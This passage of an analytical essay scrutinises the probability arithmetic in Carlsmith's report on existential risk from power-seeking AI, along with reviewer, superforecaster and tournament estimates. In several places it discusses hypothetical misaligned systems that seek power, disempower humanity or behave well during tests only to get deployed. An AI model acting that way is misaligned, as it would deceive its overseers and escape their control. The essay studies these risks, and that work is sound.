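Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as one caused by a power-seeking system that doesn't meet the APS criteria. When he used low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent. He says his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

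As a check, he also divided the argument into three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is 4.6 percent. It should be at least 5.1 percent, the product of the six, because the three premises hold in every future where all six do, but the difference is too small to matter. The close agreement is not strong evidence for the estimate, because he admits he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

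In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Expecting APS systems sooner can't explain the whole increase, because even if the first premise were certain, the other five would give only 7.9 percent. He must also have become more pessimistic about the later premises, or about catastrophes they don't cover.

### The forecasts behind the first premise

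The 65 percent is Carlsmith's own judgement, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He cites several forecasts as "quick data points", but none is a forecast of APS systems.

| Target of the forecast | Figure he cites | Does it entail APS? | Does APS entail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | Over 65% by 2070 | No | No |
| Human-machine parity (Metaculus) | 54% by 2040 | No | No |
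| AGI (Metaculus) | Median date of 2038 | No | No |
| HLMI (survey of researchers) | Over 30% or over 50% by 2066, depending on the question format | Nearly | No |
| Full automation of labor (same survey) | 3% or 10% by 2066, depending on the question format | Nearly | No |

Cotra's forecast comes from a model that uses the human brain as its reference point and extrapolates machine learning trends. Transformative AI doesn't have to involve APS systems. A collection of narrow tools for designing drugs, materials and experiments could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did without making plans. An APS system, in turn, might excel only at hacking or never leave the laboratory, and so have little effect on the economy. Cotra's figure is almost the same as Carlsmith's, but the probability of either development is not an upper or lower limit on the probability of the other.

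Carlsmith says in a footnote that AI progress that disempowered all humans would count as transformative by Karnofsky's rough definition. Disempowerment by 2070, the conclusion of his argument, therefore can't be more probable than transformative AI by 2070. His 5.4 percent estimate for disempowerment is consistent with this limit, since it is well below Cotra's 65 percent for transformative AI.

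The Metaculus questions concern general ability at about the human level, as measured by tests. A machine could pass such tests without outperforming the best humans at anything or pursuing any objective. An APS system could be a superb military strategist and still fail a chemistry exam. The forecasts show that people expected rapid progress, which also makes APS systems more likely, but they don't provide a number that can be used directly in the first premise.

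The survey figures come closest to being usable. If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do the tasks that bring power, and at an affordable price. They therefore have advanced capability, provided that "human workers" includes the best ones. They very probably have the other two properties as well, since someone who could automate the work of a general or a chief executive could presumably build a system that takes power into account when it plans. But this doesn't strictly follow. Carlsmith warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. Many would once have said that driving requires a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it.

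Forecasts for HLMI and full automation therefore give a rough lower bound on the probability of the first premise. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2066 should give APS systems at least about the same chance by 2070, and probably a higher one, because an APS system needs to excel at only some tasks. Carlsmith's 65 percent is consistent with this, since it is above both survey figures for HLMI. He also noticed that the answers about HLMI and full automation conflict, and he advised against giving the specific numbers much weight.

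The evidence for the first premise concerns other targets, but if anything, 65 percent was too low for such a modest threshold. OpenAI's internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof outdid the best humans at one kind of scientific research, and companies now sell agents that plan and act. Current models can also discuss what would happen if they had more computing power or if someone tried to switch them off, the sort of question Carlsmith uses to illustrate strategic awareness. He also required that a system use this knowledge in its plans and be able to automate the relevant tasks almost completely. On a lenient reading of those two conditions, someone could argue that the first premise is already true.

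Replacing 65 percent with 100 percent would raise the product to 7.9 percent. Whether the risk has risen that much depends on which systems the remaining premises are about.

### Which systems the later premises are about

Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold for APS. He wanted it to be "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for danger, so that it would include any system whose attempts to gain power might be worth taking seriously. He says some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers, and asks readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities.

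The wording of the fourth and fifth premises keeps their target the same, at least on paper. They concern what "some" deployed APS systems will do by 2070, which includes both the first, weak systems and any that developers build later. The right probability for the fourth premise is therefore an average over futures in which AI stays near the threshold until 2070 and futures in which it goes far beyond it.

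But many of the arguments for danger are about the second kind of future. Carlsmith explains why such systems would be hard to understand by describing a planner whose abilities in a given domain "significantly exceed" those of humans and whose thinking people may find alien and opaque. He explains why they would be hard to test by describing adversaries with cognitive abilities far beyond ours. He explains why people would deploy them anyway by imagining genetically engineered chimpanzees, much cleverer than humans, that can design vaccines, cure cancer and win elections, and that people find harder and harder not to use. He calls the human position "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable APS systems seek power in unintended ways and drive most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. A system slightly better than the best human hackers, and no better than average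 at everything else, fits none of these descriptions.

Elsewhere Carlsmith allows for weaker systems. He says APS systems need not outperform humans in every area that matters for gaining power, and that beating the best individual workers is not the same as beating the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, including other AI. He expects weaker systems to provide "warning shots", failures that frighten people but are still easy to correct. He gives the fourth premise only 65 percent partly because the systems in question might have limited capabilities. On the fifth, he points to the very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) and the disempowerment of humanity.

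His numbers therefore seem to be meant for the whole range of APS systems, although he doesn't show how much weight he gave the weak ones. This problem affects the fifth premise less than the fourth, because the fifth assumes that APS systems have already done great damage, which the weakest ones probably couldn't have done. Suppose that much stronger systems follow in 60 percent of the futures with APS systems, and that the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 80 percent in those futures and 30 percent in the rest. The overall chance of such damage is then 60 percent, close to Carlsmith's figure, and 80 percent of the futures with that damage also have stronger systems. Someone who judged the fifth premise with mainly stronger systems in mind would be only slightly off.

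### Replacing the first premise with a stronger target

The possible error can be calculated by choosing a stronger target. Carlsmith's own favourite is essentially HLMI. Take 40 percent as an illustrative probability that it arrives by 2070, between the two survey figures he cites. With his other five numbers unchanged, the product is:

0.40 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 3.2%

That covers only the futures with the stronger systems. In another 25 percent of futures, APS systems arrive by 2070 but nothing stronger does. Those futures carry some risk too, so the total risk depends on how dangerous the weaker systems are.

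| Risk of catastrophe in a future with only the weaker systems | Added to the total | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 3.2% |
| 0.9% (fourth premise at 30%, fifth at 10%) | 0.2 points | 3.4% |
| 4.0% (half the risk from the stronger systems) | 1.0 points | 4.1% |
| 7.9% (the same risk) | 2.0 points | 5.1% |

If Carlsmith was thinking only of the stronger systems when he judged the later premises, his 5 percent estimate is too high by up to 2 percentage points, a factor of about 1.6. He would then have made the error described earlier, combining the probability of a weak target with the danger of a strong one.

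If Carlsmith averaged over the whole range, 5.1 percent is already the right total for someone with his views, and the stronger systems must be more dangerous than the average of 7.9 percent. If the risk from the weaker systems is 0.9 percent, the risk from the stronger ones must be 12.3 percent. The 3.2 percent figure is then wrong because it double-counts the chance that AI stops at the lower level, once in the 40 percent and again in later premises whose probabilities he had already lowered to cover weak systems.

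Carlsmith makes this second mistake easy. He encourages readers with different forecasts to substitute their own numbers in the first premise, and says those who prefer a different milestone of AI progress "can do that, too". Changing only the number causes little trouble, though an earlier arrival might leave less time to prepare and so raise the later probabilities. Substituting a different milestone changes what all five later premises are about. Someone who put superintelligence in the first premise at 20 percent and left the other numbers alone would get a final estimate of 1.6 percent. But Carlsmith didn't estimate those five numbers for superintelligence, and the fourth and fifth would presumably be much higher.

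The same reasoning applies to a reader who thinks that APS systems already exist. Raising the first premise to 100 percent and keeping the others gives 7.9 percent, but that is right only if the mix of weak and strong systems is the same as before. The later premises need new estimates if a barely qualifying system exists in 2026. Its existence makes stronger systems by 2070 more likely, because developers have 44 years left to build them. It could also show that a system can qualify while being less dangerous than Carlsmith expected.

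### Carlsmith's defences

Carlsmith says that his standard is imprecise, that he hasn't worded the premises tightly enough for a prediction market, and that readers should hold the numbers "very lightly". This warning is candid, but it doesn't help two readers work out whether they disagree. He concedes that people who dispute a premise may interpret it differently, but answers that one person can at least keep to one interpretation throughout. He adds that the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the steps towards it. Both replies are sound, but they support using the six premises to work out one's own view, and comparing final answers with other people, more than they support comparing answers premise by premise.

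He also says that he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. His doubt is convincing, because how dangerous an ability is depends on the world around it. A system that could break into any bank in 2021 might fail against the defences of 2050. For an argument of this form, a threshold close to necessary is also better than a sufficient one, which would leave out catastrophes caused by systems just below it. But he could have used two thresholds, keeping APS as the first premise and adding a premise for the probability that much stronger systems follow by 2070. A seventh premise would have had a drawback, since critics already thought that using six pushed the result down.

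Carlsmith's remaining defence is that the discussion doesn't depend heavily on the details, so readers who want a more precise definition can supply one. That is true of most of the reasoning, since companies will compete, testing will miss things and some developers will be careless wherever the threshold lies. It is less true of the probabilities, especially the first, which might fall from 65 to 40 percent if he used his own preferred threshold instead of APS. But the possible error of 2 points in his final estimate is small compared with the range of 0.1 to 40 percent that he gets by varying the probabilities of the premises.

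### The argument in later versions

Carlsmith later wrote a shorter version of the report, which appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. This version keeps the 2070 deadline, but its first premise is about "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems", a phrase from the original report's summary. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the six premises from the shorter version and calls them a leading formulation of the argument.

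"Relevantly powerful" is more readable than "APS", but it is easy to misinterpret because it doesn't specify what the power is relevant to. Thorstad mentions that a critic could attack the premise by questioning whether anyone can build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity" by 2070. That threshold is sufficient for danger, or close to it, whereas Carlsmith meant his to be necessary. A reader who adopts this interpretation and keeps the 65 percent is applying it to systems that are much harder to build, and the resulting estimate would be too high unless the later premises already allowed for weaker systems.

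Thorstad also states each premise without assuming the earlier ones, as he notes in a footnote. This doesn't affect his own argument, because he doesn't multiply any probabilities, but it makes a large difference to anyone who assigns probabilities to the premises. Carlsmith puts the chance that power-seeking leads to total disempowerment at 40 percent, given the first four premises. Without assuming those premises, his figures imply about 5.4 percent.

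Thorstad devotes most of his paper to a criticism about another term that can shift between weaker and stronger meanings, "power-seeking". Power would help an agent achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, still less that it will pursue enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. "Misaligned" can also have weaker and stronger meanings. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but people would have no reason to fear it.

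Carlsmith's premises handle this better than a shorter argument would. The third is that systems that seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than systems that don't, the fourth that they will do a trillion dollars of damage, and the fifth that this will grow into the total disempowerment of humanity. Someone persuaded by Thorstad can accept the structure of the argument and assign lower probabilities to the premises.

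It is harder to say how far to lower them. Thorstad discusses examples of badly specified goals in simple systems. One system was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head. He argues that language models understand morality and instructions far better than these systems do. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. But this mainly shows that the model knows which answer people want. Carlsmith expects sufficiently sophisticated systems to have that knowledge whatever their objectives, and to behave well during tests if doing so helps them get deployed.

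### What the reviewers thought

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, read the report and gave their own probabilities. The table shows their probabilities for the first premise and their overall estimates, which they didn't always calculate from the premises.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% |
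| Lifland | 65% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 99% | Under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% |

The median is a little under 3 percent, but the range is so wide that the median doesn't represent any one person's view well. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, reported in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he put in his own numbers before seeing Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later adjusted to about 4. He called the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's tiny relative to the uncertainty.

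Most of the spread comes from the later premises. Estimates for the first premise range from 10 percent to over 99 percent, a factor of about ten. For the third, Thorstad gave 0.1 percent and Anonymous 1 gave 80 percent.

Some of the disagreement about the first premise may be about its meaning. Lifland asked for a more exact definition of strategic awareness, and Thorstad asked for more exact definitions of both strategic awareness and agentic planning. Anonymous 2 was hesitant about the definition of APS as a whole. Anyone who reads the definition as more demanding should think APS systems less likely to arrive and more likely to cause disaster if they do, and a few of the answers fit that pattern. Wallace thought APS systems only 10 percent likely to become feasible, but his other figures imply a 17 percent risk of disempowerment if they do, about twice Carlsmith's. Anonymous 2 thought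 them almost certain to become feasible and put the chance of great damage above 80 percent, but put the chance that it would grow into disempowerment far below 1 percent. Replacing Wallace's 10 percent with Carlsmith's 65 would raise Wallace's result from 2 to 11 percent, but that would be a mistake if the two had different systems in mind.

Other reviewers don't fit this pattern. Soares and Kokotajlo gave high probabilities for nearly every premise, while Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner thought APS systems were unlikely and would be fairly safe. They probably disagreed with Carlsmith about what will happen, and different readings of the definition can't explain a range from 0.00002 to 77 percent.

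The most pessimistic reviewers objected to the form of the argument as well as to the numbers. Soares and Kokotajlo worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complains that the premises set out how humanity might run into a catastrophe, when they could have set out how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state might also take several steps. If there were five, each with an 80 percent chance of success, humanity would get through only about a third of the time. A careful forecaster should reach the same estimate of the risk whether they start from Carlsmith's six things that all have to go wrong or Lifland's several that all have to go right, and a large difference would be a reason to recheck the numbers.

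### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, argued that 5 percent is too low because it conflicts with a simpler calculation:

1. APS systems have some chance of arriving by 2035. Kokotajlo put it at 60 percent, thought anything below 30 unreasonable, and expected Carlsmith to accept at least 10.
2. If they arrive that soon, the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 50 percent, since there will have been little time for safety research, few warning shots, and probably a rapid move to much stronger systems.
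3. The risk from these early arrivals alone is therefore at least 5 percent, and 30 percent on Kokotajlo's own figure.
4. The total risk by 2070 must be significantly higher, because APS systems could also arrive after 2035.

Both numbers are about APS systems as Carlsmith defined them. The date changes from 2070 to 2035 in both the forecast and the condition, so the two numbers can validly be multiplied, unlike numbers with the mismatched dates in the Future Fund's announcement.

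Kokotajlo's name for the result, "doom-by-APS-by-2035", is slightly inaccurate. It sounds like a catastrophe before 2035, but the 50 percent has no deadline, so the product is the probability that APS systems arrive by 2035 and cause a catastrophe at some point, possibly after 2035. This makes little difference to the conclusion, which only requires a catastrophe by 2070, at least 35 years after the systems arrive.

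Carlsmith's 5.1 percent estimate of catastrophe is hard to reconcile with both a 10 percent chance that APS systems arrive by 2035 and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. Those two figures alone account for 5 percentage points of risk, which leaves almost none for the 55 percent of futures in which APS systems arrive between 2035 and 2070. The risk in those futures would have to be about a quarter of one percent, and hardly anyone thinks that a few more years of preparation would make AI two hundred times safer.

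In his reply, Carlsmith dropped the 50 percent figure. He was less convinced than Kokotajlo that alignment would still be hard by the time anyone could build APS systems, or that developers would want to deploy misaligned ones. He was also more hopeful that people would contain failures before they spread. If early APS systems carry a 20 percent risk, later ones need a risk of about 5.7 percent to give his total, which is coherent. His revised estimate of more than 10 percent would be consistent with Kokotajlo's 50 percent if the chance of APS systems by 2035 were only 10 percent. If that chance were 30 percent, it would not be, because early systems alone would contribute 15 percentage points.

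Kokotajlo also expected that if APS systems came early, developers could quickly get much stronger ones by scaling up a bit more. Carlsmith replied that being able to build some APS systems doesn't mean being able to move quickly to systems that are far better than people at nearly any task. So Kokotajlo's 50 percent includes a high probability of getting from the first APS systems to the much stronger ones, while Carlsmith's lower figure includes a more modest one. Neither of them gave a number for this probability. Few people would now put the chance of APS systems by 2035 as low as 10 percent, so the missing number matters more than it did when they wrote.

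## Superforecasters on the same risk under different definitions

*Superforecasters* are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about near-term geopolitics and economics. In 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's report. The Future Fund started the project, and Open Philanthropy took it over under a $231,000 contract after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, collapsed. Good Judgment also asked the group when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The superforecasters therefore estimated much the same danger more than once, under different definitions.

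### How the group reached its figures

In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, independently completed nearly the same survey as Carlsmith's earlier reviewers. They gave a probability for each of his six premises and one for existential catastrophe. They were also asked whether multiplying the six premise probabilities gave a different result from estimating the risk directly, a question added because of worries about the multiple-stage fallacy.

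Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added theirs. The group's final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts as of the last round of updates in May 2023.

| Premise (by 2070, given the earlier ones) | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 67.5% | 80% |
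| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder than misalignment | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median of the direct estimates | 0.3% | 1% |

The group disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about what happens after people build dangerous systems. The product of its May medians for the first three premises is twice his, while the product for the last three is about a fiftieth of his. A different reading of "APS" might explain part of this disagreement, as with Carlsmith's earlier reviewers. One superforecaster found the definition so unclear that they gave two sets of answers, for two meanings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged the two sets so that they wouldn't distort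 the median, which is reasonable for that purpose, but the result isn't a forecast under either meaning.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The written reviews had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

### Three answers

The group's direct estimate that all six premises will hold by 2070 was 1 percent. Multiplying its medians gives 0.2 percent.

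The superforecasters gave different estimates when the questions were about AGI. These questions took their wording from the Future Fund's prize competition, in which Beckstead and colleagues counted AGI as achieved once, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AI that transformed the world as profoundly would also count. The superforecasters gave AGI a 12 percent chance by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6 percent chance that by 2200 humanity will go extinct or have its potential "drastically curtailed" through loss of control. The Future Fund's own estimate, which had no 2200 deadline, was 15 percent, and the fund had offered $500,000 to anyone who could persuade it to lower that estimate to 7 percent.

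Multiplying 0.40 by 0.06 gives 2.4 percent, about twelve times the lowest of the three answers. The 6 percent is conditional on exactly the event to which the group gave 40 percent, so the multiplication is valid in that respect. But the result is the probability of a different event from the one in Carlsmith's report.

### Why medians don't multiply

The gap between 0.2 and 1 percent involves no change of definition. Part of it may come from the way medians behave.

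Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 20 and 90 percent, and another gives them 90 and 20, so each gets 18 percent for both premises together. If a third forecaster gives each premise 20 percent, both medians are 20 percent and their product is 4 percent. If the third gives each premise 90 percent, both medians are 90 percent and their product is 81 percent. In both cases, the median of the three forecasters' own results is 18 percent. A product of medians can therefore be far too low or far too high, and it may not match any forecaster's opinion.

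Both errors seem to have occurred in this project. In September the product of the medians was 0.9 percent, but for the twenty forecasters who had given a number for every premise, the median of their individual products was about 0.14 percent. In May the product of the medians was a fifth of the median direct estimate.

The May medians alone don't show how much of that factor comes from arithmetic. Some forecasters may have given direct estimates that disagreed with their own premises, as at least two had in September. One of them gave 5 percent for existential catastrophe, although their first four answers implied only a 2.4 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage, which is supposed to come first. The other gave 15 percent for catastrophe, although their answers implied about 4 percent for disempowerment. These answers fail the entailment check unless the two were also counting catastrophes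 that don't follow Carlsmith's path. Most of the other September forecasters had multiplied the probabilities they gave for the premises.

For Carlsmith's argument, the 1 percent figure is better to quote than the 0.2 percent. The 1 percent is the median estimate of the probability of the event itself, while the 0.2 percent combines the median answers to six separate questions, which may come from six different people.

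### From APS systems to AGI

The gap between 1 and 2.4 percent has three possible causes: the target, the end date and the outcome.

The second figure should be smaller because it concerns AGI rather than APS systems. AGI as defined here, like HLMI, nearly entails APS systems, but APS systems can exist without AGI. For the same outcome by the same date, catastrophe after AGI therefore can't be much more probable than catastrophe after APS systems. The two probabilities are equal if systems short of AGI are harmless.

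The 80 percent for APS systems and the 40 percent for AGI pass the entailment check for the same reason. Carlsmith noted that the two are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but left open whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. The gap seems defensible, since a system could outdo every human hacker decades before AI can replace plumbers and nurses at $25 an hour. The forecasts for 2100 are harder to explain this way. Someone who gives APS systems 80 percent by 2070 and AGI only 60 percent by 2100 must think there is at least a 20 percent chance that APS systems exist by 2070 and AGI still doesn't exist by 2100. That is coherent, but in that scenario AI's abilities would have to stay uneven for at least thirty years.

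The later end date, by contrast, raises the AGI figure and is probably the main reason it is higher. If AGI arrives in 2060, Carlsmith's deadline leaves ten years for a catastrophe and the AGI question leaves 140. Nobody asked this group how its 6 percent would change with an earlier deadline, but superforecasters in another project put the risk of extinction, given AGI by 2070, at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. If the 6 percent shrinks in the same proportion, it becomes 2 percent by 2100, and the product falls from 2.4 to 0.8 percent. That is a little below the direct estimate of 1 percent, as it should be for a more demanding target. A 2070 deadline would lower it further.

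The outcomes also differ. The AGI question covers any loss of control that drastically curtails humanity's potential, whether or not it begins with a trillion dollars of damage. This should raise the AGI figure somewhat, but it is unclear how much.

So the 1 percent and 2.4 percent estimates are compatible, but a reader might mix numbers from the two definitions. Multiplying the 80 percent for APS systems by the 6 percent for AGI gives 4.8 percent, which is double the group's figure for AGI and close enough to Carlsmith's own estimate that it might seem to confirm it.

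### Whether disempowerment is a catastrophe

Carlsmith gave the sixth premise 95 percent, and the superforecasters' final median was 40.

Someone could forecast part of this premise by estimating the probability that machines that took control would create a flourishing world. But Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, which is one reason he didn't defer to the group. Two people could agree on every detail of a future in which humans live comfortably under machine rule and still disagree about whether humanity's potential has been destroyed.

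The individual answers from September look more like a disagreement of that kind than uncertainty about a shared question. Of the twenty forecasters who gave a number, eleven said 75 percent or more, seven said 20 percent or less, and two said 50. Six of the seven low answers came from the ten forecasters with expertise in AI. Someone who takes "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction would naturally give a low answer.

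A median is a poor summary when opinion is split into two camps. If ten people say 97 percent and nine say 10 percent, the median is 97 percent, but it drops to 10 percent if two of the ten switch to the lower figure. The fall from 76.5 to 40 percent between September and May may therefore reflect a few people changing their minds, or new participants joining, more than a general shift in opinion.

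Including this answer in the product as a probability lowers the estimated risk by changing what counts as a disaster. The first five May medians multiply to about 0.5 percent, and the sixth, 40 percent, reduces that to 0.2 percent. A reader who would regard permanent loss of control as a disaster in any case should stop at the fifth premise and leave out the 40 percent. A reader who cares only about extinction should replace it with the probability that everyone dies given disempowerment.

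### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

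*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither superforecasters nor specialists materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion. One participant later said that their subgroup had barely argued, so the lack of agreement may be weaker evidence about the arguments than it seems.

The organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent by 2100 and the median AI expert 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13 and 12 percent.

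The tournament's 0.38 percent and Good Judgment's 1 percent are forecasts of different outcomes, so the lower figure doesn't show that the tournament's superforecasters were less worried. The tournament's outcome is much narrower. If machines took permanent control and left a million people alive, Carlsmith's fifth premise would be true, but the answer to the tournament's question would be no. The tournament's question also covered thirty more years and every way in which AI might cause extinction, not only a loss of control. The narrower outcome would lower the tournament's estimate and the other two differences would raise it, but the forecasts don't show which of the three matters most.

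The threshold of 5,000 clearly affected the answers. Several teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be extraordinarily difficult. They pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, roughly ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, and an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. These are good reasons to doubt that the population would fall below 5,000, but not to doubt that an AI could take over the world's governments, armies and industries.

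Hadshar's comparison with earlier estimates mixes different outcomes. One row lists Carlsmith's 5 percent and Ord's 10 percent, both for existential catastrophe, beside the tournament's figures for extinction, though the notes explain the difference. In the row for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, Carlsmith's entry is about 14 percent, which is his probability of a trillion dollars of damage. Damage on that scale needn't kill anyone, so the entry greatly exaggerates how far he and the superforecasters disagree about mass death.

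### The closest match

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume AGI by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction. They defined AGI almost exactly as the Future Fund had. The superforecasters said 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, and the AI experts said 6 and 7 percent. Good Judgment's group, also assuming AGI by 2070, had given 6 percent by 2200, twice the superforecasters' figure. The main remaining difference in wording is that Good Judgment's group was asked about extinction or drastically curtailed potential, and the superforecasters only about extinction. One might expect the broader outcome to get about twice the probability.

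Hadshar labels the answers "AI Extinction risk" and says that assuming AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate for 2100, from 0.225 percent to 1 percent. But the question, as she quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction without mentioning a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1 percent. If respondents took the later question literally, assuming AGI made no difference to their estimate. The fourfold increase holds only if they were thinking of extinction caused by AI, as many probably were, since the question had just mentioned AI.

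The two groups were much further apart on when AGI would arrive. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070, and the tournament's gave 13 percent. The definitions are nearly identical, so they can't explain the gap. The tournament's participants answered alone and without incentives between November 2022 and February 2023, while Good Judgment's group discussed the question and could update until May, when ChatGPT had been out for six months. Differences in who took part may also have mattered. The tournament's figures imply a 0.4 percent chance of AGI by 2070 followed by extinction by 2200 (0.13 × 0.03). Good Judgment's figure of 2.4 percent is six times as high, because its forecast of AGI is about three times the tournament's and its estimate of the risk after AGI is twice as high.

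The tournament participants' answers changed even more when they were asked about other targets. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects their forecasts (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). The table adds Good Judgment's forecasts for comparison.

| Target | Superforecasters' chance by 2070 | Project |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems | 80% | Good Judgment |
| "Advanced AI": one system that passes a two-hour Turing test and three other tests | Over 50% (median date 2060) | Tournament |
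| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | About 42% (straight line between 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100) | Tournament |
| AGI: cheap AI can replace all human labour, or has an equal effect | 40% | Good Judgment |
| AGI: nearly the same definition | 13% | Tournament, later survey |
| Transformative AI: world output grows by over 15% in a year | 3.8% | Tournament, later survey |

Much of this ordering makes sense. A system could pass four tests without replacing all workers, and regulators or scarce materials could hold growth below 15 percent even if it did replace them. The gap between 42 and 13 percent is harder to defend, unless the superforecasters expected Bostrom to apply the word loosely.

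Some of the superforecasters' answers conflict in ways that differing definitions can't explain. They gave a 3.8 percent chance to transformative AI by 2070, but only 3 percent to growth of over 15 percent in a year by 2100. The survey defined transformative AI by that same growth, so it can't be more likely by 2070 than the growth is by 2100. Similarly, about 38 percent of them agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, while only 26 percent gave it even odds by 2070. Hadshar concludes that their views appear inconsistent. Their forecasts of these distant events evidently vary with the name of the event as well as its definition.

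### A wider outcome and a longer period

A smaller Forecasting Research Institute study from April and May 2023 shows how much the outcome and the end date can matter together. The institute recruited eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk, mainly superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about it. The sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent. The concerned group put it at 20 percent, more than 160 times as high.

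The groups then considered whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, by causing extinction, major declines in population or very low self-reported well-being. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics gave a probability of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent, which is only a third higher. This ratio slightly overstates the agreement, because two probabilities of that size can't differ by a factor of 160. In percentage points, the gap only halved, from about 20 to 10. Because both the outcome and the period changed, the answers also don't show whether the sceptics mainly expected harm to come later or to stop short of catastrophe.

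### How accurate the forecasters have been on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. Four of the tournament's questions were about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad, where AI reached gold level in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these results in *What did forecasters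 get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and also found that participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was.

This record is a reason to raise the superforecasters' probabilities that AGI will arrive, but it is much weaker evidence about what AGI would do. Suppose Good Judgment's 40 percent by 2070 should have been 80. Keeping the 6 percent risk if AGI arrives would double the overall risk from 2.4 to 4.8 percent. But in the added scenarios, AI develops faster than the group expected, leaving less time to prepare, so the 6 percent might need to rise too.

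## Why published dates for AGI differ by decades

Forecasts published in 2026 put AGI anywhere from 2027 to 2050. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they also answered different questions. Only some of them assumed that AGI will arrive this century, and their definitions of AGI vary widely.

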